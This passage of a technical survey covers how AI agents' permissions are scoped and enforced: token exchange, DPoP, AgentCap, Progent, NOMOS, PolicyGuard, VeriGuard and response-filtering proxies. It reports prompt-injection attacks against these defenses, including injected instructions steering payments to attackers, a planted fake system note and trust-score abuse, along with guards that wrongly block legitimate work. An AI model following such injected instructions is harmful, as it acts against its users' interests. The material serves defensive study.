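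A tracker could define a scope for each of its forty projects, though this would be tedious. It could also keep project-level permissions outside the token. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* starts an agent with no permissions and records the ones a task needs, such as creating a ticket in project X. The enforcement point looks up the record when the call arrives.

The harness also has to turn the engineer's login into something narrower. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define token exchange for this purpose. In the example it would work like this:

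1. The harness sends the authorization server the engineer's token and, to identify the agent, a token of the agent's own.
2. It names the tracker as the target and asks for `issues:read`.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its policy.
4. It issues a new token for the tracker, which the harness attaches to the agent's calls.

The new token can express delegation, where it names both the engineer and the agent acting for her, or allow impersonation, where it identifies only the engineer to the tracker. Delegation leaves a better record, but implementations vary. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026 draft) points out that existing standards don't define one consistent way to represent the acting party across different kinds of token.

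Token exchange doesn't guarantee a narrower token, since the authorization server decides what to issue. A request that combines several scopes and services can also grant more access than intended. If the harness requests read and write scopes for a tracker and a wiki together, both scopes apply to both services, so an agent that should only read one and only write to the other needs two tokens.

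The engineer's original token also stays valid after the exchange. If the agent can read it from a file, the narrower token protects very little. "OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" (Jones et al.) creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so revoking the original won't necessarily cancel the new one.

### What a bound token proves

Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. In *RFC 9449*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe DPoP, which ties a token to a cryptographic key. The harness creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The authorization server binds the token to the public key, and the harness signs a new proof for every request. A thief who copies the token but not the private key can't produce that proof.

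The DPoP proof covers the HTTP method, the address without its query, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. It doesn't cover the query, the other headers or the body. Suppose the harness sends `GET /issues?project=payments`. Someone who captured that request could change `payments` to `payroll`, and the signature would still be valid. *DPoP & resource leaks*, a discussion of a draft of the standard, includes a participant's example of a payment request whose amount and destination account are in the body. Encrypting the connection should normally prevent the capture, and a server that remembers the identifiers can reject a reused proof. If the token were limited to the `payments` project, the altered issues request would also fail.

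The proof is less useful for calls to MCP servers than for ordinary web requests, because an MCP server over HTTP receives its tool calls as POST requests to one address. The signed method and address are therefore the same whether the agent is listing issues or deleting them.

Binding a token to a key also doesn't protect against a misled model, because the harness will correctly sign whatever the model proposes. Fett and colleagues state that a valid proof isn't enough for an access decision. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, key-bound tokens prevented no more harmful calls than ordinary tokens with the same scope. But that test replayed calls from misled models, and key binding is meant to protect against token theft. Separate checks with stolen tokens and altered proofs all ended in refusal.

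The token should also expire when the task ends. The server has to choose the expiry time in advance, so a ten-minute token for a two-minute task still works for eight minutes afterward unless something revokes it. A short lifetime limits how long a forgotten or stolen token can be used, but it offers little protection during the task, when an injected instruction may need only one call to do harm.

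All of this also depends on servers implementing OAuth correctly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total.

### Cloudflare's task templates

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, which Silverlock published in August 2026, combines these pieces. It is a vendor's reference architecture, so it describes how the pieces should fit together but reports no test of how well they work.

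The main idea is to define permissions once for each kind of task, in a template written by someone with standing authority. For example, a template might allow a reconciliation job to read three tables and post to one channel. When a run starts, the access engine keeps only the template permissions that both the agent service and whoever started the run also hold. It then applies the resource owners' policies to set the run's maximum permissions.

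Silverlock's example is a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. Its ceiling lasts ten minutes and allows one report, two ledger reads, a vendor support operation and a summary posted to a fixed channel. The identity broker, which issues credentials, exchanges the service's broad identity for a token limited to this run. The token is bound to a key that the harness holds and the model never receives. The harness checks each call against the ceiling, and the run loses some of its permissions before the harness releases protected data to the model. An agent that needs more access has to start a new task with its own authorization.

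DPoP does not sign the body of a request, so the harness must also freeze each request before checking it, as the code at the call site did.

A company could maintain one issue-tracker template for "summarize the open issues in a project", with the project filled in at the start of each run. The project should come from the engineer's request, before the agent has read anything in the tracker. Templates suit recurring jobs. An engineer who asks for something nobody anticipated would have no template, and people would be tempted to write a very general one.

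### AgentCap: a token for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, go further and issue a token for each authorized request. The model proposes a call and declares its purpose, such as `pay_bill`. A policy engine then applies seven checks in order:

1. The agent isn't sandboxed, meaning cut off after earlier suspicious behavior.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalog.
3. Protected arguments have an acceptable source.
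4. The declared purpose is on the list for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any prerequisites, for example checking the balance before paying.
7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

If every check passes, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. The token also has a lifetime and a budget, the number of calls it permits. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A separate gateway forwards the call to the tool only if the signature is valid and the token has not expired, has budget left and matches the call.

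The declared purpose is limited evidence because the model writes it. A misled model can give `pay_bill` as the purpose while paying an attacker. The engine catches this by checking the arguments. It refuses the token if the payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction note. It accepts a recipient the user named, even if that recipient also appears in untrusted text.

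An agent can pass part of its authority to a helper in the same session. The helper's token keeps the same action and resource, and its budget and lifetime can't exceed the original's. RFC 8693 doesn't require these limits.

An attacker who couldn't steal money might still use the trust score to stop an agent from paying bills, just by getting it to attempt something forbidden. The score starts at 0.8. Each denied call multiplies it by 0.7, while a normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score. The sample policy requires 0.8 for sending money, so one denial would lower the starting score to 0.56 and block payments. By this formula, the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to recover.

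Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked cases from a newer version of AgentDojo and on 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, no defense | Tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
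| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

Without an attack, AgentCap lowered GPT-4o's task completion rate on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points (three of 97 tasks) and GPT-5.4's by 7.2 points (seven tasks). On InjecAgent, the rates fell by 3.9 points (two of 51 tasks) and 2.0 points (one task), respectively. Each condition ran only once, so differences this small could partly be chance.

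Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o targeted only the text of the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls can't protect. In others, the policy left an argument unprotected or failed to label a field as untrusted. The test conditions also favored the policies, which were written from the tool definitions and the descriptions of the benchmark's own tasks and weren't tested against attackers who adapted to them. A company whose employees make unexpected requests would probably see more refusals.

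In a smaller controlled test, a baseline that limited only lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out. AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls.

AgentCap's own gateway checks these tokens. The bank or tracker behind the tool may still accept an older, broader credential, so AgentCap has to assume that the agent can reach the backend only through the gateway.

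### Progent: permissions from the request

AgentCap's policies must be in place before the user makes a request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead writes the policy from the user's request, before any outside text enters the model's context. The policy lists the permitted tools and conditions on their arguments, and ordinary code rejects all other calls.

For the issue summary, a first policy might allow `list_issues` for payments and `read_issue` with any number. After the list is returned, the model can propose limiting `read_issue` to the numbers on it. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy permits anything the old one didn't. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. If text in a bug report leads the model to propose adding `send_email`, the solver classifies the change as an expansion,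 which requires approval.

Some expansions of an agent's permissions are legitimate. A user may ask the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, and nobody knows which tools the list requires until the agent opens the email. The solver can detect that permissions would expand, but it can't determine whether the expansion is legitimate.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on Agent Security Bench from 70.3% to 3.9%. Without any updates to the first policy, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. The main results came from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The approval step therefore didn't contribute to the 1.0%, which depended on the model proposing sensible policies even after reading hostile text. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6%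 of updates needed review.

Shi, He and colleagues also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task. That helps the agent plan, but it makes the low attack rate weak evidence that Progent would limit what the agent reads. And since Progent checks calls between the agent and its tools, it doesn't narrow the permissions of the tracker's token.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran Progent on their version of AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed fewer ordinary tasks (68.04% compared with 78.35%) and fewer tasks under attack (59.64% compared with 74.88%). Its generated policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls. Shi, He and colleagues had found in their own tests that Progent maintained utility. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao developed a competing system, but the failure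 they describe is to be expected when a model has to infer a task's permissions from a sentence or two.

### Who decides what the minimum is

Some tasks have no single smallest sufficient set of permissions, although the principle of least privilege assumes that someone can identify one. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 29.8% to 33.3% of the tasks generated from Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, at least two grants were sufficient and neither contained the other. The same was true of 3.2% of the tasks built from the methods of a single resource on Google's services.

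For example, an agent that needs to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can be granted either of two permissions. The `bigquery` permission covers 286 methods, some of which can change data, in 10 services. `cloud-platform.read-only` is Google's read-only credential, but it covers 565 methods in 27 services. A company worried about sabotage should prefer the read-only grant, while one worried about leaks might well prefer `bigquery`. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often real agents face such a choice. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

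Even when a smallest set of permissions exists, finding it automatically is difficult. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to predict which of fifteen permissions an office task needs. Compared with giving the agent all fifteen, limiting it to its department's role removed 27.9% of the severity-weighted exposure, and adding the predictions raised this to 84.4%. However, these figures include the removal of permissions that the tasks needed, and the combined system withheld at least one needed permission in 23 of the 100 test tasks.

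Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite tradeoff in the same role. On its own, it withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model, but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks while staying precise about what it grants, but no configuration met both criteria.

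A missing permission stops the work and somebody complains within minutes, but an unnecessary one causes no trouble until an attacker exploits it or the agent uses it by mistake. AWS warns against the resulting habit of widening an agent's permissions after each access error without asking whether the access was legitimate, and never revoking the additions. Tools can make this habit easier. For example, AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's system, shows the user which permission a refused call lacked. This helps when the call was legitimate, but it also makes it easy for the user to grant a permission that an attacker needs.

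Asking a person to approve every call isn't a solution either. Silverlock recalls that Windows once asked for confirmation so often that people clicked without reading. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an approval means nothing if the person can't understand what it permits. It also recommends choosing the agent's plan before trimming its permissions. Even with carefully trimmed permissions, an agent that summarizes issues by running a shell script needs far more authority than one that calls `list_issues`.

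### Reviewing grants from activity records

One way to check whether a grant fits its task is to review how it has been used. Cloudflare's design includes a Grant Review Loop, which compares task templates with records of past runs. It proposes removing a permission if many successful runs never used it. It proposes adding one if the same refusal repeatedly occurs alongside failed work, and the task's definition and the resource owner support the access. A policy owner decides whether to accept each change, which applies only to future runs. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer similarly generates policies from logged activity.

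In the example, a month of records would show that the summarizing agent never updated an issue or sent an email, and the administrator could remove both abilities with little risk. Using these records is much better than relying on a guess made the day the agent was set up. It can also catch excess permissions that would otherwise persist, because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

But the permissions an agent has used are imperfect evidence of the ones it needs. Silverlock acknowledges that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and that an unused permission may be needed for a rare recovery. The records may also omit activity outside the harness and the monitored network. The policy owner who reads the proposals may be the person who originally granted too many permissions to avoid support tickets.

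Logs are least reliable for identifying excessive access that succeeded. If the engineer has been getting answers from the agent about payroll issues, the log shows successful reads, and a policy generated from it would preserve her access to payroll. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare the log with the engineer's own rights, but the tracker's log may not contain those rights if every request arrived under the agent's token.

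## Turning a written policy into executable checks

Companies usually keep their access rules in documents that managers or lawyers wrote for human staff. Even if code enforces the rules, companies still need the documents, because people agree on and revise the rules there. Somebody therefore has to translate the documents into code.

Suppose the example company's policy includes the sentence "Get the reporter's agreement before closing an issue." A programmer has to work out which calls close an issue, what counts as agreement, whether one agreement can cover three issues, and where the code can find a record of the agreement. A policy may contain dozens of sentences that leave this much unspecified.

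### A benchmark with written policies

Most of the studies below use *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test environment for customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help while following a written policy. The agent has tools to read and change a simulated database. There are 50 airline tasks, 115 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In airline and retail, success depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. Because agents are inconsistent, studies also report how often an agent completes the same task several times in a row.

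Some of the tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. For example, the airline tool for canceling a reservation will cancel a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that in 78% of failures by the small model GPT-4o mini, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

To prevent this, they wrote four call-site checks by hand, which they call gates. One gate blocks cancellations that the rules on fares, timing and insurance don't allow. With the gates, the model's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 5% of another gate's were, so even a few hand-written rules need auditing. The gates made little difference on the retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own conditions. The gates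 also let a call through if their own code fails, which would be a poor choice for an access rule.

### The four passes of NOMOS

An engineer has to write and maintain every gate of this kind. To reduce that work, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, developed a compiler that turns a policy document into rules for a gate. It has four passes:

1. **Parse** splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from.
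2. **Extract** uses a language model to turn clauses into candidate rules. For each one, the model picks a condition from a fixed list and names the tools it applies to. NOMOS runs this pass five times and later keeps only the rules that a majority of runs produced.
3. **Resolve** compares each candidate with the definitions of the tools, then repairs or rejects the ones that cannot work.
4. **Materialize** writes the remaining rules to a file, each with the sentence it came from, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

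Only Extract uses a language model. The model mapped the airline sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" to the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool `update_reservation_flights`. Resolve confirmed that the tool exists and accepts the reservation number needed to check the condition. The gate blocks any call to that tool for a basic economy booking.

NOMOS automatically matches policy sentences to conditions and tools, but people still have to prepare the list of conditions and the code that evaluates each one. Yu and colleagues used 34 conditions across the three τ²-bench domains. NOMOS cannot enforce a clause if nobody has written its condition.

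The gate records facts only from tool results and what the user has written, never from the model's own claims. Injected text may lead the model to claim that the user has approved a transfer, but the gate will still have no record of an approval. However, the gate trusts structured data in tool results, so an attacker who sent the user a small payment might appear in the account's history and become a known payee. AgentDojo's attacks cannot add records like this, so the results below don't measure this risk.

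Each attempted change also uses up the customer's confirmation, even if it fails. In one conversation, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking the customer to reconfirm. The gate refused the second attempt, and the agent handed the customer over to a human. The rule protects the customer if the agent alters the booking between attempts, but here it stopped a booking the customer wanted.

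### The rule that blocked authentication

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. Yu and colleagues paraphrase this as "authenticate the user before any action". The model turned the requirement into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. But the rule also blocked the only tools that can authenticate anyone, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` and `find_user_id_by_email`, so no retail conversation could have got past authentication.

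A human employee would understand that looking up the customer is how authentication happens. Code applies the rule exactly as written.

Resolve finds this error with a table that lists which tools can satisfy each condition. If a rule blocks a tool that could satisfy the rule's own condition, Resolve removes that tool from the rule. The repaired rule still covers ten other tools. However, Resolve checks only one rule at a time, so two rules could each block the tool needed to satisfy the other's condition, and the gate would load both without a warning.

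Over the five runs, Extract produced 79 candidate rules for airline and 53 for retail. Resolve repaired or rejected 36.7% of the airline rules and 13.2% of the retail rules because of structural defects.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy its condition | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| Checks an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
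| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

Most of the other candidates were duplicates from the repeated runs. NOMOS merged these and dropped four candidates that appeared in too few runs, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

Yu and colleagues also compiled a separate batch of candidates with all the checks turned off. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. Using a larger extraction model didn't remove the problem. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the agent authenticated the customer, but the airline domain has no authentication tool.

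A defective rule can also do nothing, and nobody complains about it, just as nobody complains about an unnecessary permission. In a policy for AgentDojo's Slack setting, one compiled rule checked an argument called `recipient` on tools that have no such argument, so it never refused those calls. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases until Yu and colleagues added a check that corrected the rule.

### Replaying old conversations

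A rule can pass every structural check and still misstate the policy. Under the telecom policy, the agent must "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Resolve found no defect because the condition and the tool both exist.

To find such rules, NOMOS replays recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate completed its task, and counts how many of the calls each rule would have refused. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%), above the 90% threshold for flagging a rule. The same condition also guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The repair therefore removed the rule from payment requests and kept it for restoring phone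 lines.

The replay requires no language model, but the company needs recordings that include the calls it wants to test. No successful airline run included a call to send a compensation certificate, for example, so the replay could not test the confirmation rule on that tool.

It also misses rules that are wrong only some of the time. No airline or retail rule reached 90%, yet the basic economy rule also refuses cabin upgrades that keep the same flights, which the policy allows. Yu and colleagues found four such mistaken refusals when they reviewed the calls the gate would have blocked in successful runs.

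### Violations and task success

Yu and colleagues tested the gate with an agent running on gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model that a company can host itself. They counted violations among state-changing calls using a separate, hand-written set of 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules. Counting with the compiled rules would have hidden whatever the compiler had missed.

| Domain and condition | State-changing calls executed | Violations, strict reading | Violations, permissive reading |
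|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline, with gate | 116 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail, with gate | 582 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The confirmation clause requires the agent to list the details of a change and obtain an explicit yes, but it can be read in two ways. The strict reading requires a separate yes for each change, while the permissive one lets a customer approve several announced changes at once. Close to half of the ungated airline agent's violations under the strict reading are allowed under the permissive one, but the gate greatly reduces the violation rate under both.

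Reasonable readers can disagree about such clauses more than a policy's writers might expect. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 159 calls, weighted toward violations, against the same clauses. It agreed with the hand-written rules only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements, 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause, 30 were Claude's mistakes about facts in the transcript, and three were violations that the hand-written rules had missed. Whoever turns the clause into code has to pick one reading and should probably tell the policy's writers which one.

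Of the 40 remaining violations in retail, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had not translated into rules. The table includes these violations only because the hand-written set covered those clauses.

On the airline tasks, the agent with the gate made a third as many changes as the agent without it, and the gate refused 226 further attempts. The agent with the gate still completed 47.6% of tasks, compared with 39.2% without it, and its chance of completing a task four times in a row rose from 21.2% to 34.4%. Only the second improvement was statistically significant. On the retail tasks, the completion rate changed little, from 52.4% without the gate to 50.2% with it.

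The difference between the domains comes from the scoring. An airline agent that makes a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task, so a refusal from the gate gives it a chance to recover. In retail, the benchmark often counts a run as successful even though the agent broke the policy. Of the 239 retail successes without the gate, 52 included a violation under the strict reading.

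### Where the permissions come from

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for its banking setting, and NOMOS compiled it into three rules. They compared the result with Progent, in which a language model writes permissions from each user's request. They tested both defenses against the same attacks, using the same model for the agent.

| Defense | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
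|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The source of the permissions explains most of the difference in attack success. Twelve of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without giving the account number. The request doesn't identify a recipient, so permissions based on it cannot restrict who is paid and would allow the attacker's account number as well as the right one. NOMOS's rule applies however the user words the request, because it comes from the bank's policy, which allows payments only to recipients the user has named or who already appear in the transaction history.

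In one of these tasks, NOMOS's gate protected the user but also refused the legitimate payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

Yu and colleagues note that they could test only the version of Progent in which a model writes the permissions, because its public code includes no hand-written ones. They also caution that, with only 16 banking tasks, the difference between the two defenses when there was no attack could be due to chance. Finally, they report revising their banking policy once, after its first version blocked ordinary tasks, so the 70.8% was not measured on unseen tasks.

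The 0.0% counts only cases where the attackers achieved their exact goals. In 8 of 288 attacked cases, the agent responded to an injected instruction by paying someone already in the transaction history, which the rules permit. The software is also proprietary, so outsiders can read the compiled rules but cannot rerun the compiler.

The rule about recipients also interferes with legitimate work much more in some jobs than in others. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, a similar rule helped reduce attack success from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Much of the work there consists of acting on links and channels that the agent finds in messages, and the rule treats those the same as an attacker's. The example engineer names the payments project in her request, so a rule of this type would not interfere with her task, but it would block an agent that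 she asked to email whoever had reported each issue.

### A model that judges each call

NOMOS can only enforce conditions written in advance, and many rules depend on the conversation in ways that are hard to anticipate. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counted 43 requirements in the airline policy, 29 of which depended on the dialogue or on earlier tool results. For example, an agent must offer insurance and get an answer before booking, but the booking call may be identical whether or not the agent did so.

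PolicyGuard therefore gives the decision to a second language model. Before each state-changing call, this model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool. It then allows the call or blocks it and explains why, for example because the agent still has to ask about insurance. The share of airline tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% with GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

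In a version without the checklist, Kang and colleagues removed the dialogue from the judging model's input. The agent failed every attempt at the tasks that required a change, because the judge could not confirm that the customer had agreed to anything.

A model judge requires a model call for every proposed change and guarantees nothing about any particular answer. When Yu and colleagues built their own version, it made 347 model calls in 250 conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer than with NOMOS's gate. Task success was about the same. With a smaller, locally hosted judge, the agent did significantly worse than with the gate.

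The judging model also reads text that attackers may have written. Kang and colleagues planted a fake system note in tool results to make the request look already approved. In tasks where the agent should have refused, it changed the database in 2 of 96 runs with PolicyGuard, compared with 11 without it. Neither of the two runs followed the planted note, but a test with one fixed note is weak evidence of how PolicyGuard would perform against a determined attacker.

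### Guard code that passes tests

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model writes guard code in ordinary Python before the agent is in use. The model assigns the policy's sentences to tools and invents examples of requests that comply with or violate each rule. It turns the examples into tests, then writes and rewrites the guard code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. A person can review the assignments and the code. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes an agent-building component that uses the resulting software, ToolGuard.

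The code runs without a model and gives the same answer every time, but its quality depends on the tests. If the model misunderstands a policy sentence, it may write a test and a guard that share the mistake. On 61 human-written tests, the best guards passed an average of 82% per tool when people also assigned the policy sentences to tools, and 75% when the whole process was automatic. In 22 airline tasks where the customer asks for something forbidden, the guards raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%.

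Results with newer models were less favorable. Kang and colleagues found that ToolGuard raised GPT-5.4's success over four attempts from 46% to 52% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58%, because it blocked too many legitimate changes. They say the guards receive only a call's arguments, but Zwerdling and colleagues designed them to also receive the chat history and look up records with other tools, so the comparison may not reflect the full design.

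### Guard code with a proof

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical proof. A language model writes a policy function and a contract that states what must be true before and after the function runs. For instance, the contract might require the function to return "deny" whenever an email's recipient is outside the company. A program called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the contract for every possible input. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the code.

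This is a stronger guarantee than passing a set of tests, but it covers only the step from contract to code. A language model also wrote the contract, and Miculicich and colleagues say a person has to confirm that it matches the user's intent. If the model had written the telecom rule backward in the contract, the proof would still have succeeded. As in ActGov, a model also supplies facts at run time, so a proved function can still receive the wrong recipient.

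On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard reduced attack success from an average of 51.9% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. Asking a model whether each action complied also reduced attack success to zero, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the proof. The benchmark therefore shows that the whole process works well, but not how much the proof contributes.

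Policy languages such as Cedar offer a less demanding kind of verification. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had one model write Cedar rules. Cedar's own tools checked the rules for errors and contradictions, and a second model compared them with the original text. The original was an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. The generated rules blocked 94% to 100% of the recorded runs in which the agent tried to change a record. However, the test measured how much of the policy the rules covered, and an agent that is blocked from making almost any change may not be useful.

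*AutoCedar* (2026) translated written policies into executable ones in 200 cases where the correct policy was known. Its output was equivalent to the correct policy 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. About one in nine of its policies still allowed or refused something it shouldn't have.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
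| Hand-written gates | The coded rule runs on every call it guards, unless the gate's own code fails | An engineer writes and maintains each rule |
| NOMOS | The same decision for the same facts, from rules without the known structural defects | People prepare the conditions for each domain |
| Tested guard code | The code passed the tests that a model wrote, if generation finished | Model calls during preparation, and a review of the rules and code |
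| VeriGuard | The code meets its contract | A person checks the contract, and a model supplies the inputs at run time |
| PolicyGuard | Nothing about any single decision | A model call for every proposed change |

Hand-written checks are probably still best for access rules such as the project restriction, because these rules are few and easy to state. Automatic translation is more attractive for a long policy that changes often, provided that somebody reviews the translated rules and tests them against past work.

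### Rules that resist translation

Checks on tool calls can't enforce rules about what the agent says, which is why some attacks got past AgentCap. In AgentDojo's travel setting, four of the five attacks that succeeded against NOMOS only required the agent to recommend something to the user. Kang and colleagues point out that an agent can also promise a refund without calling any tool.

A gate also can't make the agent do something it has left out. If the policy requires the agent to cancel a flight and the agent doesn't, Zwerdling and colleagues' guards have no tool call to inspect. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses required steps by turning the policy into a workflow, tracking each open request and guiding the agent through the remaining steps.

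Rules that need judgment often become weaker when they are turned into executable checks. NOMOS's banking policy forbids changes that the account holder didn't ask for. For changes other than payments, the gate approximates this rule by looking in the user's messages for words such as "update" or for an instruction to act on a document. A similar rule in the travel setting let an injected calendar event through because it counted the user's request to send an email as asking for a change. Other rules depend on facts that appear in neither the call nor the conversation, as in PhantomPolicy's cases.

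Zwerdling and colleagues' system sets aside any rule it cannot check and records the reason for a human reviewer. The example company could keep a similar list, so that the people responsible for the policy know which rules depend on the model alone. It could then send the most important decisions under those rules to a person.

Most of these tests also concern changes to data and provide little evidence about reads. PolicyGuard doesn't check read-only calls, and the violation rates for NOMOS exclude them, so opening a customer's record for no good reason would not have counted as a violation in those rates.

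## Filtering a response before the model reads it

Permission to read an issue normally covers everything written in it. The engineer in the invented example is allowed to read payments issues, so the tool, the gateway and the tracker can each correctly approve the call that puts the database password into the model's context. Preventing this requires a separate decision about which parts of an approved response the model receives.

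This difference affected some of Microsoft's customers in January 2026. A company can label emails confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot Chat from processing them. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a code error let Copilot use labeled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* said the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see. The users had written those emails themselves, so only the restriction on Copilot failed.

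Ordinary code can delete a password from a tool's response before the harness adds the response to the model's context. Once the password is in the context, controls can only limit the damage from its exposure.

### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for making this decision, called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). OBPE is a proxy between the agent and the backend that handles both the call and the response. "Out-of-band" means that the rules are kept where the model can't read or change them. All four authors work for Redpanda, a data infrastructure company that sells a version of OBPE. They also released a simpler version that runs over HTTP and used it in their experiment.

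A component called a connector, written for each backend, first translates the call into terms that rules can refer to, such as the agent, the action and the fields involved. The rules themselves are in Cedar, with added notes for operations that Cedar lacks, such as masking. The proxy then works through these steps:

1. It permits, denies or defers the call. Every call starts out denied until a rule permits it. A deferred call waits for an outside decision, and nothing reaches the backend in the meantime.
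2. It narrows the request by adding the policy's conditions to the agent's query and lowering the maximum number of records. If the call changes data, the proxy can also remove arguments that the agent may not set.
3. It sends the narrowed request to the backend and receives the raw response.
4. It drops records that fail the policy's conditions.
5. It removes fields that the agent may not receive.
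6. It masks sensitive values in the fields that remain, including text that matches a pattern, such as an access key.
7. It cleans up the material around the records, such as error details, and delivers the result.

The proxy should drop records before it removes fields. One rule might drop issues marked confidential while another hides the confidentiality mark from the agent. If the proxy removed the mark first, it couldn't tell which issues to drop.

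A proxy can apply the same condition by narrowing the query or by filtering the returned records. Narrowing is better when the backend supports it, because the unwanted records never leave storage. But the two queries are easy to combine incorrectly. Suppose the agent's query is `project = payments OR project = payroll`, and the proxy appends `AND confidential = false`. Many query languages would apply the new condition only to payroll and return confidential payments issues. A connector that can't guarantee both conditions will hold must refuse the call.

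Millstone and colleagues write what the agent receives from a permitted read as a formula:

```
E_A = Sanitize(Encode(μ(Project_{F′ ∪ I}(Filter_{φ_R}(B_C(ρ))))))
```

It starts with the innermost brackets and works outward.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
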